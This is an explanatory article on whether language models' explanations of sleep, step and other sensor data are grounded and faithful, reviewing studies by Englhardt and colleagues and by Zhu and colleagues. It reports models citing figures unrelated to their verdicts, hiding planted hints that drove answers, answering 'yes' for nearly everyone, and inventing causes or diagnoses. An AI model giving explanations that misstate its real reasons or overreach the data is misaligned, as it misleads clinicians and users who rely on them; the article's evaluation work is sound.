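# Whether language models' explanations reflect the numbers they are given

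## What it means for an explanation to reflect the numbers

A large language model is a program that continues text, which can include numbers, one small piece at a time. Researchers have given language models tables of step counts, sleep times and laboratory values and asked for an interpretation in ordinary prose. The prose is usually fluent, but it may fit almost anyone, whatever the table contains, and the figures quoted in it may have had no effect on the model's answer.

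An explanation is any text in which a model gives reasons for an answer or interprets data, whether it comes before or after the answer. Reasoning written out before the answer is called chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach, using prompts that gave eight worked examples with their intermediate steps, followed by a new question. For a problem about tennis balls, the steps are roughly that there are five balls to begin with, two cans of three add six, and five plus six is eleven. Large models imitated the pattern, and the largest model's accuracy more than doubled on one benchmark of maths word problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the approach has since become standard.

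When Wei and colleagues had the model answer first and reason afterwards, it was about as accurate as with no reasoning at all. So in arithmetic, writing out the steps before the answer can help the model get it right. The researchers described the chain of thought as a window onto the model's behaviour, but said that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They also read 50 chains that ended in the right answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence.

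### How a table becomes text

A language model receives a table as one long string of characters. Englhardt, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *From Classification to Clinical Insights*, the University of Washington study of wearable data and depression that appeared in a journal in 2024, supplied 28 days of readings in 16 columns, counting the date. They tried four layouts and kept Markdown, a plain-text format in which vertical bars separate the cells, because the models classified depression best with it. (That is a test of the final answer. It does not directly measure how well a model reads off a single cell.) The excerpt below follows the same layout, with five days of invented figures for one person:

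```
date|step_count|time_asleep(hours)|
day 1|8000|7.1|
day 2|7900|6.9|
day 3|2100|4.0|
day 4|8200|7.2|
day 5|7800|7.0|
```

The Washington layout is harder to follow than five short rows. The step count is the tenth entry in its row, and its only label is in the heading line, up to 28 lines earlier. In one sample row, the step count of 11430 is between 29, the number of nearby Bluetooth devices, and 40, the number of periods of sitting still. Where a device recorded nothing, the cell contains "nan", for "not a number". Reading the wrong column by one place gives a figure that is in the table but means something else.

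### Where the readings and the labels come from

Step and sleep columns like these come from passive sensing, which means collecting data such as steps, sleep, location and phone use from devices without asking the person anything. The Washington study used GLOBEM, a data set of such readings from University of Washington students. Undergraduates wore a Fitbit and ran a phone app in the background for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021 (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *GLOBEM Dataset*). The data set covers 497 people, some of whom took part in more than one year.

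The students also filled in weekly questionnaires, which included the PHQ-4 from the second year on. The PHQ-4 has four questions about the past two weeks, two on anxiety and two on depression. Each answer is scored from 0 to 3, so the total ranges from 0 to 12. According to McGill University's *Anxiety & Depression (PHQ-4)*, a total of 6 to 8 counts as moderate distress and 9 or more as severe, and a high score is a reason to look further but not a diagnosis.

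In their depression task, Englhardt and colleagues labeled students "yes" if their total score was above 5 and "no" if it was 0. A student who reported constant worry but no low mood would score 6 on the two anxiety questions alone and so be labeled "yes". Because the labels are this rough, a match between the model's final answer and the label is a poor guide to the quality of its explanation.

### One short night, four sentences

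In the invented table, the person walks about 8,000 steps and sleeps about seven hours on four of the five days. On day 3, they walk 2,100 steps and sleep 4.0 hours. Suppose someone asks a model whether this person shows signs of depression, and the model answers yes with a one-sentence explanation.

"Changes in sleep can affect mood" is a generic statement. It would fit almost any person's data, so it conveys nothing about this table. Nothing in a different person's table could make it false either. The sentence also contains no figure that could be wrong, so a reviewer who only counts errors will find none, and an error count on its own therefore favours vague text.

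"Sleep fell to 4.0 hours on day 3" is specific because it is true of some data sets and false of others. Here it is also numerically accurate. If it said 3.0 instead of 4.0, it would be just as specific but wrong. Such an error is easy to spot in five rows and much easier to miss in a table of 448 cells. Accuracy also covers dates and trends. "Sleep declined steadily over the five days" misquotes no number, but it is wrong because sleep was back to 7.2 hours on day 4.

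The sentence "Sleep fell to 4.0 hours on day 3 because of stress" still gives the right figure, but it adds a cause that the table doesn't show. The table has no column for stress, and it would look the same if the person had caught an early flight, sat up with a sick child or taken the tracker off halfway through the night. This fault is called epistemic overreach, which means that an explanation implies more than the available data can justify, even though its figures are right.

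What the data can support depends partly on how closely behavior is related to mood, and GLOBEM gives some idea of this. Xu and colleagues looked for the features most closely tied to depression scores in every year of their data. The strongest were sleep duration over the previous two weeks and the number of times a student unlocked the phone at night, with correlations reported only as above 0.1 in size, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Shorter sleep went with higher scores, but one short night in five is still very weak evidence about anyone's mood.

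Hedging makes it harder to judge whether an explanation goes beyond the numbers. "The short night could indicate stress" is harder to fault than "because of stress", since almost anything could indicate stress. A loose enough hedge keeps the explanation from claiming too much, but the remark would then fit anyone who ever slept badly. Reviewers will agree on whether the number in the cell is 4.0, but they will disagree about whether a given sentence overreaches or is too vague.

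An explanation is grounded if it is specific, numerically accurate and limited to what the data support. "Day 3 had both the shortest sleep and the fewest steps of the five days" meets all three criteria.

### Plausible is not the same as faithful

A grounded explanation describes the table but can still misdescribe how the model reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction. They traced this sense of "faithful" to a 1985 paper and complained that researchers kept conflating the two ideas. Later work generally takes the distinction from them. Their example is a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with its reasons, and assumes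 that the program used those reasons. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it carries unwarranted legal weight.

With the invented table, the explanation can go wrong in two ways. In the first, the model writes "sleep fell to 4.0 hours on day 3, so the answer is yes", but when a researcher deletes day 3 and asks again, it still answers yes. The sentence was grounded, but the answer seems not to have depended on the day 3 figure. The model may answer yes for nearly everyone, as GPT-4 did when Englhardt and colleagues added the official diagnostic criteria for depression to the prompt. It answered yes for as many as 98.89 percent of the samples, although half of them had the label "no". Any figures it quoted under that prompt can have had very little effect on its answers.

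An explanation can also leave out a number that drove the answer. Suppose the model writes only that steps stayed near 8,000 on most days, and answers yes. If the researcher deletes day 3 and the answer flips to no, then day 3 drove the answer even though the explanation didn't mention it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models frequently took their answer from a hint planted in the prompt and never mentioned the hint in their reasoning. It also cites work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the task right. A model needs intermediate steps for a long sum but probably not for a yes-or-no guess about depression, which is a reason for caution about explanations of such guesses.

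Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, build both directions into one measure. They add a cue to the question, for instance that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and a second model reads the reasoning and predicts whether the cue changed the outcome. Recall is the share of real influences that this reader catches. Specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone. The score is

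√(recall × specificity).

If a model cited the short night in every explanation, a reader who trusted the explanations would identify every case where the short night influenced the answer, but would wrongly infer an influence in all the others. Recall would be 1, specificity 0 and the score 0. Specificity matters for health data because a model that lists every odd reading in a table will nearly always mention the one that influenced its answer.

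*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written chain rather than bypassing it. The three criteria are whether the chain determines the answer, whether it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and whether changing the chain changes the answer. A model fails the second if it relies on day 3 without mentioning it, and the third if it had settled on "yes" before writing the chain, no matter how well its text matches the table.

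Faithfulness does not guarantee accuracy either. A model might misread 4.0 as 3.0, answer yes because of the 3.0, and write that in its explanation. The explanation would be faithful, since it gives the model's actual reason, but it would state the wrong number for the person.

### Which test can answer which question

| Question | A test that can answer it | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
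| Is the text specific? | Set each sentence beside other people's tables and see whether any of them would make it false | The text and several tables |
| Is it numerically accurate? | Look up every figure, date and trend, by eye or with a program | The text and its own table |
| Does it stay within what the data support? | Take the claims one at a time and ask which recorded measurement could justify each | The text, the table and knowledge of the subject |
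| Is it faithful? | Edit the input and run the model again, or see whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers on other inputs | The model itself, and many runs |

Nobody can tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Clinicians who rate a summary as convincing are measuring its plausibility. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, but the highlights would not show how the system had reached them.

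Editing the input also has weaknesses. Day 3 has two unusual readings, a short night's sleep and 2,100 steps. If a researcher blanks only the sleep figure, the step count may be enough to produce the same yes, even though the short night also contributed to the original answer. Tests of this kind often assume that each part of the input contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption without endorsing it, and it is unlikely to hold for sleep and activity. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add that the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, that trivial punctuation changes can alter an answer, and that a model may ignore the input and answer from background knowledge. One changed or unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence. Herrewijnen and colleagues still accept that if an explanation credits a feature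 and the answer stays the same without it, this can count against the explanation.

It makes more sense to ask how often a model's explanations are faithful than whether they are. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for a graded measure like this because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. The grade will depend on the test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every available method is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. A model whose explanations score well on quiz questions with planted hints may not do as well when it explains a month of sleep and step counts.

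## People checking explanations against the data table

Anyone who has an explanation and the table behind it can check whether the figures match, without access to the model. Englhardt and colleagues recruited 15 people to do this for 480 pieces of text from four models. The graders marked whole responses, and one wrong number was enough to fail a response. Englhardt and colleagues report in their abstract that GPT-4 referenced numerical data correctly 75 percent of the time. This is the share of responses that passed, so GPT-4 got far more than 75 percent of the individual numbers right.

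### What the graders had in front of them

The four models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, PaLM 2 from Google, and a copy of GPT-3.5 that the researchers trained further on GPT-4's explanations. Each model received one student's month of data in the 448-cell layout described earlier, where 420 cells hold a measurement or mark a missing one and the rest hold dates. The researchers chose only tables from students with a PHQ-4 score above 5, because they expected those months to contain the most trends and anomalies.

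The prompt described the model as a data analyst helping a psychiatrist. It said that the data contained no explicit information on mood and asked for specific trends or data points that could "spark fruitful conversation with a mental health professional." Each of the four models produced eight responses to each table, for a total of 32 per table.

The graders were adults recruited through fliers near a university campus or by word of mouth. They needed no knowledge of mental health. Each got one table, a plot of every column over time, and an online form with all 32 responses to that table in random order. They were told that each response should take 1.5 to 2 minutes, or roughly an hour in total, and were paid with a $20 gift card.

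This arrangement is better for comparing models than for establishing how accurate any one of them is. One person graded all four on the same data, so a strict grader or an awkward table would have affected all four alike.

### Four yes-or-no questions

For each response the graders answered four questions:

1. Does the response include numbers?
2. Are these numbers consistent with the data?
3. Does it identify specific trends?
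4. Are these trends consistent with the data?

Dates count as numbers, but list numbering doesn't. The second question gets a "yes" only if every number is right. The instructions' examples of errors include a response that puts the longest sleep on May 9 when the plot shows June 2, and one that gives the shortest distance traveled as 127 meters when the table shows 1,270. A response with no numbers also gets a "no" on the second question, and a response with no trends gets a "no" on the fourth.

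The invented five-day table from the previous section, with its one night of 4.0 hours, is small enough to show what these rules reward:

| Sentence | Has numbers | Numbers all right | Has a trend | Trends all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in sleep can affect mood | no | no | no | no |
| Sleep varied a good deal | no | no | yes | yes |
| Sleep declined steadily | no | no | yes | no |
| Sleep was shortest on day 3, at 3.0 hours | yes | no | yes | yes |
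| Sleep was shortest on day 3, at 4.0 hours | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sleep was shortest on day 3, at 4.0 hours, because of stress | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The sentence about stress gets full marks because Englhardt and colleagues told the graders to ignore a response's conclusions about mental health and check only its description of the data. This limit was sensible for graders without clinical training, but it means a response can get a perfect score no matter how far its conclusions about mental health go beyond the evidence.

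The instructions count variability as a specific trend, along with minimums, maximums, averages and movements up or down, so an explanation gets credit for "Sleep varied a good deal." Because almost anyone's sleep varies over a month, a high score for identifying trends is weak evidence that a model's explanation was specific to the person.

The wording of the second question is a smaller problem. The question is whether the numbers "are included in the provided data," but a correct average, or a sleep time the model has converted from minutes to hours, doesn't appear in any cell. The graders must have used their own judgment in these cases, and checking an average of 28 readings properly takes a calculator and more than two minutes.

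None of the four questions is about omissions, so a response to the five-day table could pass even if it reported that steps stayed between 7,800 and 8,200 on four days and left out day 3.

### The scores

Englhardt and colleagues found that GPT-4 did best across the questions. It was more likely than PaLM 2 to cite numbers and to get every trend right, with scores above 75 percent, although PaLM 2 also identified trends at a high rate. They published the full results as a bar chart without printed values, and their text gives no score for PaLM 2 or either version of GPT-3.5, so the exact gaps between the models are unknown. PaLM 2 had done slightly better than GPT-4 at classifying depression, so a model that is better at classification evidently isn't always better at citing the data.

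The paper later restates this result as the share of responses with errors. A quarter of GPT-4's responses contained at least one numerical error, or about 30 of 120, since the 480 responses were split evenly among four models.

They point out that a response with an error in it often describes other trends correctly, and that a user can easily confirm an outlier by looking at the data. A reader can indeed check a reported day with 55,755 steps by glancing at a plot. But a reader will not notice from a plot that 294 minutes of sleep should have been 249, and most of the cells in a table are ordinary values like these. They also argue that the harm depends on the use, since a wrong figure in a question for the patient is less risky than one in a statement that shapes a clinician's impression.

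### From whole responses to single figures

How accurate is GPT-4 per figure, if three quarters of its responses are free of errors? Suppose that every response cites n figures and that each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is pⁿ, so

pⁿ = 0.75, and p = 0.75^(1/n).

A GPT-4 response that the researchers print in full cites ten dated values. With n = 10, p comes to 0.972, or about 97 percent accuracy per figure. The answer depends on n, which they do not report for the graded responses:

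| Figures in each response | Accuracy per figure that gives 75% flawless responses | Flawless responses if accuracy per figure stays at 97.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4% | 87% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 75% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 56% |

The last column shows that the rule penalizes detail. If two models read cells equally well, the one that cites twice as many will fail much more often. A model that cites one number per response and gets it right nine times in ten would score 90 percent, ahead of GPT-4, despite reading the table considerably less accurately.

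Assuming that errors are independent is generous, because one mistake can cause several wrong figures. A model that reads the adjacent column may misquote several values in a row, and one that mistakes the date may get everything about that day wrong. The possible range of accuracy can be calculated without this assumption, again with ten figures per response and a quarter of responses faulty. If each faulty response has exactly one wrong figure, 2.5 percent of all figures are wrong and accuracy is 97.5 percent, the highest possible. With three wrong figures in each faulty response, accuracy falls to 92.5 percent, and if every figure in those responses is wrong, it falls to 75 percent. The estimate of 97 percent is therefore near the top of the range, and the true accuracy is probably somewhat lower.

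Even at the optimistic accuracy of 97.2 percent, a clinician who reads summaries for 20 patients, with ten figures in each, would read five or six wrong figures, and nothing in the text would mark them.

### Vague responses and wrong ones get the same mark

"Changes in sleep can affect mood" gets a "no" for numerical accuracy because it contains no figure, while "Sleep was shortest on day 3, at 3.0 hours" gets a "no" because its figure is wrong. The difference matters when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, whose reasoning Englhardt and colleagues had already found to be mostly generic. A low score for such a model could mean that it misquotes the table or that it rarely quotes it.

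Dividing one score by another separates the two. A response can get a "yes" for accurate numbers only if it also got a "yes" for having numbers, so

accuracy among responses that cite numbers = (share with all numbers right) ÷ (share with any numbers).

In a hypothetical comparison, two models each give 120 responses. Model A cites numbers in 30 of them and gets everything right in 27 of those. Model B cites numbers in all 120 and gets everything right in 90.

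| | Has numbers | Numbers all right | Accuracy when it cites numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Model B | 100% | 75% | 75% |

B does more than three times as well as A on the published measure, but A does better among responses that cite numbers. Giving either figure alone would be misleading, because A reaches its 90 percent by citing no numbers in three out of four responses, and a reader who wants to learn about the patient is still better off with B.

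GPT-4's own result also depends on how many of its responses cited numbers. A quarter of its responses contained an error only if practically all of them cited numbers. If 90 percent did, and 75 percent of all responses were fully correct, then 15 percent contained a wrong figure and the remaining 10 percent contained no figures. Accuracy among the responses that cited numbers would then be 83 percent.

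The scoring penalizes responses that cite no figures, which favors GPT-4 over a vaguer model. It also penalizes a response for a single wrong figure, which puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage if it cites more figures than the other models do. Counting the right and wrong figures in each response would have avoided both effects, but it would have been more work for the graders.

### One grader for each response

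Fifteen graders scored 32 responses each, which makes 480, the total that Englhardt and colleagues report. Each response therefore appears to have had only one grader. Without a second grader for at least some responses, nobody can calculate how often two graders would have agreed or how many errors a typical grader missed.

There is reason to think that they missed some. Ten figures in two minutes leaves at most 12 seconds to find each one among 448 cells, and that is before any time goes on the trends. Suppose that graders caught four faulty responses in five and never failed a correct one. An observed pass rate of 75 percent would then correspond to a true rate of t, where

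t + 0.2 × (1 − t) = 0.75,

which gives t = 0.69. Mistakes in the other direction are possible too. If graders caught every fault but wrongly failed one correct response in 20, the true rate would be 79 percent. The eight responses from each model to the same table may have made the work easier, because they probably mention many of the same highs and lows, and a grader who has looked up a value once will recognize it the next time.

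The number of tables is also small. With 32 responses per table, 480 responses need only 15 tables, all from undergraduates at one university. If GPT-4's 120 responses were independent of one another, the usual margin of error around 75 percent would be about 8 points either way. They aren't, because they come in batches of eight that share a table and a grader. A table with many gaps, or a lenient grader, shifts the whole batch. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between responses in a batch, the margin grows to about 12 points, from 63 to 87 percent. (The 0.2 is only an illustration, since the researchers report neither a correlation nor a margin of error.)

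The finding that GPT-4 usually quotes the table correctly still holds, but this means that a later study reporting a rate of 70 or 80 percent for another model would not show a difference from GPT-4. The rate could also be lower for longer records. Englhardt and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recalled details less accurately as the prompt grew.

### The graded text had no verdict to explain

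In the classification experiments, the researchers asked the model to hypothesize about the person's overall mental health, with detailed explanations, and then to give its best guess, yes or no, on whether the person was depressed. For the graded responses, they replaced both instructions with the request for trends and data points.

In one example they present of the graded text, GPT-4 wrote that time at home dipped to 456 and 167 minutes on May 14 and 15, and that the person slept only 75 minutes on May 4 but 514 on May 13. A grader would look up the four values with their dates, check the plot for a mid-month dip, and ignore the remark that erratic sleep can point to stress, anxiety or other disorders.

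The 75 percent therefore measures how well GPT-4 describes a table when asked to. The rate may be higher or lower for the reasoning it gives before a verdict on depression. A request for specific data points encourages the model to cite figures, whereas a request for a hypothesis about mental health lets it generalize. The model might also choose different figures when it has a conclusion to support. The graded responses did not end in a yes-or-no verdict, so grading them could not test whether an explanation was faithful to one.

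### Ten figures and a conclusion that needs none of them

Englhardt and colleagues also print one complete GPT-4 response from the classification experiments. No grader's marks accompany it, but it is the best available view of how GPT-4 used figures when it did have to reach a verdict. It goes through seven kinds of measurement:

| Measurement | Figures cited | Suggested meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 55,755 on May 11; 2,050 on May 20 | Changing energy or mood |
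| Time at home | 1,240 minutes on May 12; 5 minutes on May 19 | Withdrawal or lack of interest |
| Phone screen time | 819 minutes on May 21; 138 minutes on May 19 | Changing need for distraction or communication |
| Sitting still and moving | 1,402 and 38 minutes on May 20 | Fatigue or lack of energy |
| Sleep | 249 minutes on May 10; 679 minutes on May 12 | Disturbed sleep |
| Variety of places | An entropy of 0 on most days | A routine life, with little interest in new activities |
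| Phone calls | None, as there was little data | Fluctuating social contact |

GPT-4 then answers yes. Its stated reason is that activity, time at home, phone use and sleep all vary, and that "this inconsistency could reflect symptoms such as fatigue, loss of interest, and disturbed sleep."

The ten dated values are very specific, but outsiders can't look them up because the rules for GLOBEM prevent the researchers from releasing the raw table. Two of the values can be partly checked. In every row of data that the paper and its earlier version print in full, the minutes spent sitting still and the minutes spent moving add up to exactly 1,440, the number of minutes in a day. The values 1,402 and 38 also add up to 1,440, so GPT-4 very likely copied both from the correct row. The fixed sum also means that either value can be calculated from the other, and that the time "sitting still" must include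 the night's sleep. The person was therefore awake and still for considerably less than 1,402 minutes.

The conclusion, however, would fit any 28 days of readings that were not all identical. For most of the measurements, GPT-4 quotes a high reading and a low one and labels the gap inconsistency. It gives no normal range for a student and no threshold for an unusual gap. The sentences about fluctuation would read just as well with the figures of someone who sleeps between 6.5 and 8 hours and walks between 5,000 and 12,000 steps.

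GPT-4 counts variation in steps and sleep as evidence of depression. But it also counts a lack of variation as evidence when location entropy (a measure of how evenly someone divides their time among different places) hardly changes, treating this as a possible sign of lost interest. It has almost no data on phone calls, but still suggests that social contact may be fluctuating.

The figures could have supported a more specific explanation. Sorted by date instead of by measurement, they fall into two short periods. The person slept about four hours on May 10, took 55,755 steps on Saturday, May 11, and on May 12 slept for more than 11 hours and spent over 20 hours at home. This looks like one very long day on foot, perhaps a hike or a race, followed by a day of recovery. The table isn't enough to confirm that, so a clinician would have to ask. But the order of events is a fact about this person,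 and it offers an ordinary explanation for four of the ten figures. GPT-4 put the steps, the hours at home and the sleep under separate headings and never connected them.

The verdict doesn't follow from the diagnostic criteria in the prompt either. Those criteria require five or more symptoms within the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. GPT-4's summary lists three possible symptoms, describes them as fitting "some" of the criteria, and answers yes. With this prompt, GPT-4 answered yes for nearly everyone.

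If the ten figures match the table, a grader would give this response four yeses, because every claim the grader could check would be true. The grader would not mark the inference from inconsistency to depression.

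## Claims that go further than the data allow

The Washington graders checked GPT-4's figures and, as instructed, ignored the conclusions it drew from them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined such conclusions in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*. They generated 14,922 explanations of unusual days in students' lives and had a language model look for claims that went further than the sensor readings allowed, a problem they named epistemic overreach.

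### Days, evidence and prompts

The readings come from three data sets on American college students: GLOBEM, plus StudentLife and CollegeExperience, which both come from Dartmouth College. Zhu and colleagues looked for days on which a student's activity, sleep or self-reported mood was low by that student's own standards. For each measure they calculated

z = (value that day − the student's recent average) ÷ the student's usual day-to-day spread,

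where the spread is the standard deviation. They kept days with a z of −1 or lower. For a student who averages seven hours of sleep with a spread of one hour, any night of six hours or less qualifies. If readings follow a bell curve, about one day in six will be this low, so many of these "anomalous" days were fairly ordinary and may have had no particular cause.

They sampled 829 such days. For each one, a model received the student's baseline, the readings for that day and the two days before it, and one of three levels of evidence. The first level has only activity, sleep and mood. The second adds signs of phone use and social contact, such as calls, screen time or nearby Bluetooth devices. The third adds context: calendar entries, classes and deadlines in StudentLife, and location and the university's academic calendar in the other two.

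Two prompts asked what may have contributed to the day. The open prompt gave only soft reminders, such as to separate observations from interpretations and avoid unwarranted certainty about causes. The bounded prompt strictly required the model to use only the listed evidence, propose only causes it could trace to the data, treat blanks as missing, hedge when the evidence was weak and keep events in order.

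Zhu and colleagues ran both prompts on three small models: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. With three levels, two prompts and three models, there were 18 explanations for each of the 829 days, or 14,922 in total.

Even the open prompt included some reminders to be careful. Someone who asks an app why they slept badly gives no such reminders, so models may well overreach more often in ordinary use than they did with the open prompt.

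### Sixteen yes-or-no items

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, judged every explanation on 16 items, marking an item "yes" when the explanation contained that form of overreach. The last column gives the share of items in each group marked "yes" under the open prompt, across the three data sets.

| Kind of overreach | Items | What earns a mark | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 3 | Naming an unsupported cause, treating things that occurred together as cause and effect, or supplying a mechanism nobody observed | 0.295 to 0.394 |
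| Confidence | 3 | Presenting a guess as clear or likely, hedging too little, or drawing a broad conclusion from a few days | 0.232 to 0.263 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | Inferring a condition or a state of mind, or making the day sound like a serious problem | 0.167 to 0.220 |
| Missing context | 3 | Ignoring gaps, reading a gap as normal behavior, or assuming facts nobody supplied | 0.017 to 0.035 |
| Timing | 4 | Putting events in the wrong order or on the wrong day, or a cause after its effect | Almost 0 |

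An explanation's score is the share of the 16 items marked "yes". With the open prompt, the mean score was 0.168 in StudentLife (about 2.7 items per explanation), 0.139 in GLOBEM and 0.142 in CollegeExperience.

The score counts kinds of overreach, so an explanation that names five unsupported causes gets one mark on that item, the same as one that names only one cause. But a short phrase like "because of stress" can get marks on several items.

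The three items on causes account for at least 40 percent of all the marks in each data set. Zhu and colleagues do not report what share of explanations had at least one mark, but the group scores give a minimum. Open-prompt explanations in StudentLife averaged 0.394 on the causal items, so at least 39 percent of them must have had a causal mark, and the real share could be much higher.

In one CollegeExperience case, GPT-5-nano was asked to explain a student's low mood on a day when the student slept 8.25 hours and took 10,632 steps. It wrote that neither reading obviously explained the mood, but still offered broader causal and psychological interpretations. Claude marked seven of the 16 items.

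The models made almost no timing errors, but the task made such errors easy to avoid. There were only three days to keep in order, and the prompt identified the last entry as the day in question. A 28-day table gives a model many more chances to attach a reading to the wrong date.

### What the bounded prompt changed

The bounded prompt lowered the mean score by about 40 percent in each data set, but the effect varied greatly between models. Each cell below gives the open score, then the bounded score.

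| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

GPT-5-nano overreached the most under the open prompt. Under the bounded prompt, its overreach score fell by about 60 percent, while Qwen's fell by only 6 to 18 percent. This put GPT-5-nano well below Qwen and not far above Llama. The ranking of these models by overreach therefore depends on the prompt used.

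For Llama, the bounded prompt raised the score in three of the nine combinations of data set and evidence level. Zhu and colleagues advise caution about these increases, because the open scores in those combinations were already close to zero and the increases were at most about a quarter of an item. The scores may have risen because the bounded prompt requires an interpretation as well as observations, so a model that would otherwise only list the readings has to say what they might mean.

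Telling models to be accurate has had limited success on other material too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models generalized the findings more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

### More data did not reliably help

If overreach came from a shortage of evidence, richer evidence should reduce it. It did in GLOBEM, where the open-prompt overreach score fell from 0.164 to 0.125, and in CollegeExperience, where it fell from 0.165 to 0.102. In StudentLife, the score barely changed across the three levels of evidence (0.170, 0.167 and 0.168).

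Llama's score on GLOBEM fell from 0.123 to 0.016, which accounts for about nine tenths of the decline on that data set. The average for the other two models fell only from 0.185 to 0.180. In CollegeExperience, both Llama's and Qwen's scores fell. GPT-5-nano scored slightly higher at the third level than at the first in all three data sets, under both prompts.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that StudentLife had the highest overall score because its deadlines and classes help a model tell plausible stories about stress and workload. The scores by level don't support this very well. StudentLife explanations scored just as high at the first level, where the model saw no deadlines or classes and the three data sets had almost identical scores (0.170, 0.164 and 0.165). StudentLife came out ahead only because scores for the other two data sets fell as the model saw more evidence. Their broader point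 still holds, since a calendar entry can show that an exam was near without showing that the exam caused the bad night.

More data also doesn't help if the data are wrong. In one GLOBEM case, a student was recorded as sleeping 25.67 hours in a day, and the researchers' method flagged this as *low*, with a z of −2.03. The student's average must have been even higher, so the sleep readings had gone wrong well before that day. GPT-5-nano called the value anomalous for this student and suggested possible explanations. Claude marked six of the 16 items, and those that Zhu and colleagues list concern causes and certainty. None of the 16 covers accepting an impossible reading, although pointing it out would have been the most useful thing the explanation could do.

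### Can the judge be trusted?

Zhu and colleagues do not report comparing Claude's scores with a person's. Two of them independently scored 100 explanations but compared their scores only with each other's. They agreed 75 percent of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach.

The two raters agreed on 86.3 percent of individual items, so they disagreed on about 2.2 of the 16 items per explanation. Claude marked only about 1.9 items per explanation on average across the whole audit, so much of their agreement was probably on items that neither marked. Their total scores differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the bounded prompt's average effect in any data set. Averaging over thousands of explanations removes most random disagreement of this kind, but not a consistent tendency to be strict or lenient. Their scores did correlate strongly (0.817, where 1 is a perfect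 correlation), so the rubric seems better for ranking explanations than for measuring how much they overreach.

Other audits have compared a model judge with human annotators, a comparison missing here. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7 percent of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9 percent. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had two people and a model judge decide whether quotations supported clinical claims, and each pair agreed on 88.6 to 91.4 percent of a 70-item sample. These figures don't establish that Claude is reliable on a different rubric, especially one on which two of the rubric's designers agreed less often. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used several model judges and found that the choice of judge also affected the results, with a more lenient judge producing lower rates of unsupported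 claims.

According to the instructions printed in the paper's appendix, each row Claude received also stated which prompt had produced the explanation. Claude may have judged text labeled as bounded more leniently. The label can't explain the whole effect, though, because Qwen's explanations had the same labels and their scores fell far less than GPT-5-nano's.

The strict judging rule is another difficulty. Zhu and colleagues told Claude not to use outside knowledge or common sense to justify an explanation. Under that rule, "the short night may have lowered your mood" is unsupported even if research has linked short sleep to low mood in general. The rule is defensible, since a general link doesn't establish what happened to one student on one day. But the models were asked what may have contributed, and three days of readings are hardly ever enough to answer that. A model's score therefore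 depends partly on how readily it answers the question at all.

### A perfect score for saying nothing

The invented table from earlier, which has one night of 4.0 hours, shows what the score rewards. The marks below follow a literal reading of the 16 items and were not assigned by Claude.

| Sentence | Items marked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in sleep can affect mood | None | 0 |
| Sleep was shortest on day 3, at 3.0 hours | None | 0 |
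| Sleep was shortest on day 3, at 4.0 hours | None | 0 |
| Sleep was 4.0 hours on day 3, which may suggest stress | Unsupported cause, state of mind | 0.125 |
| Sleep was 4.0 hours on day 3 because of stress | Unsupported cause, state of mind, overstated certainty, too little hedging | 0.25 |

The first three sentences get the same perfect score, although the first is generic, the second misquotes the table and only the third is grounded. The Washington rubric has the opposite bias, since it fails any text without numbers and gives full marks to the sentence about stress. Neither rubric is enough on its own to identify a grounded explanation, but using both would come much closer.

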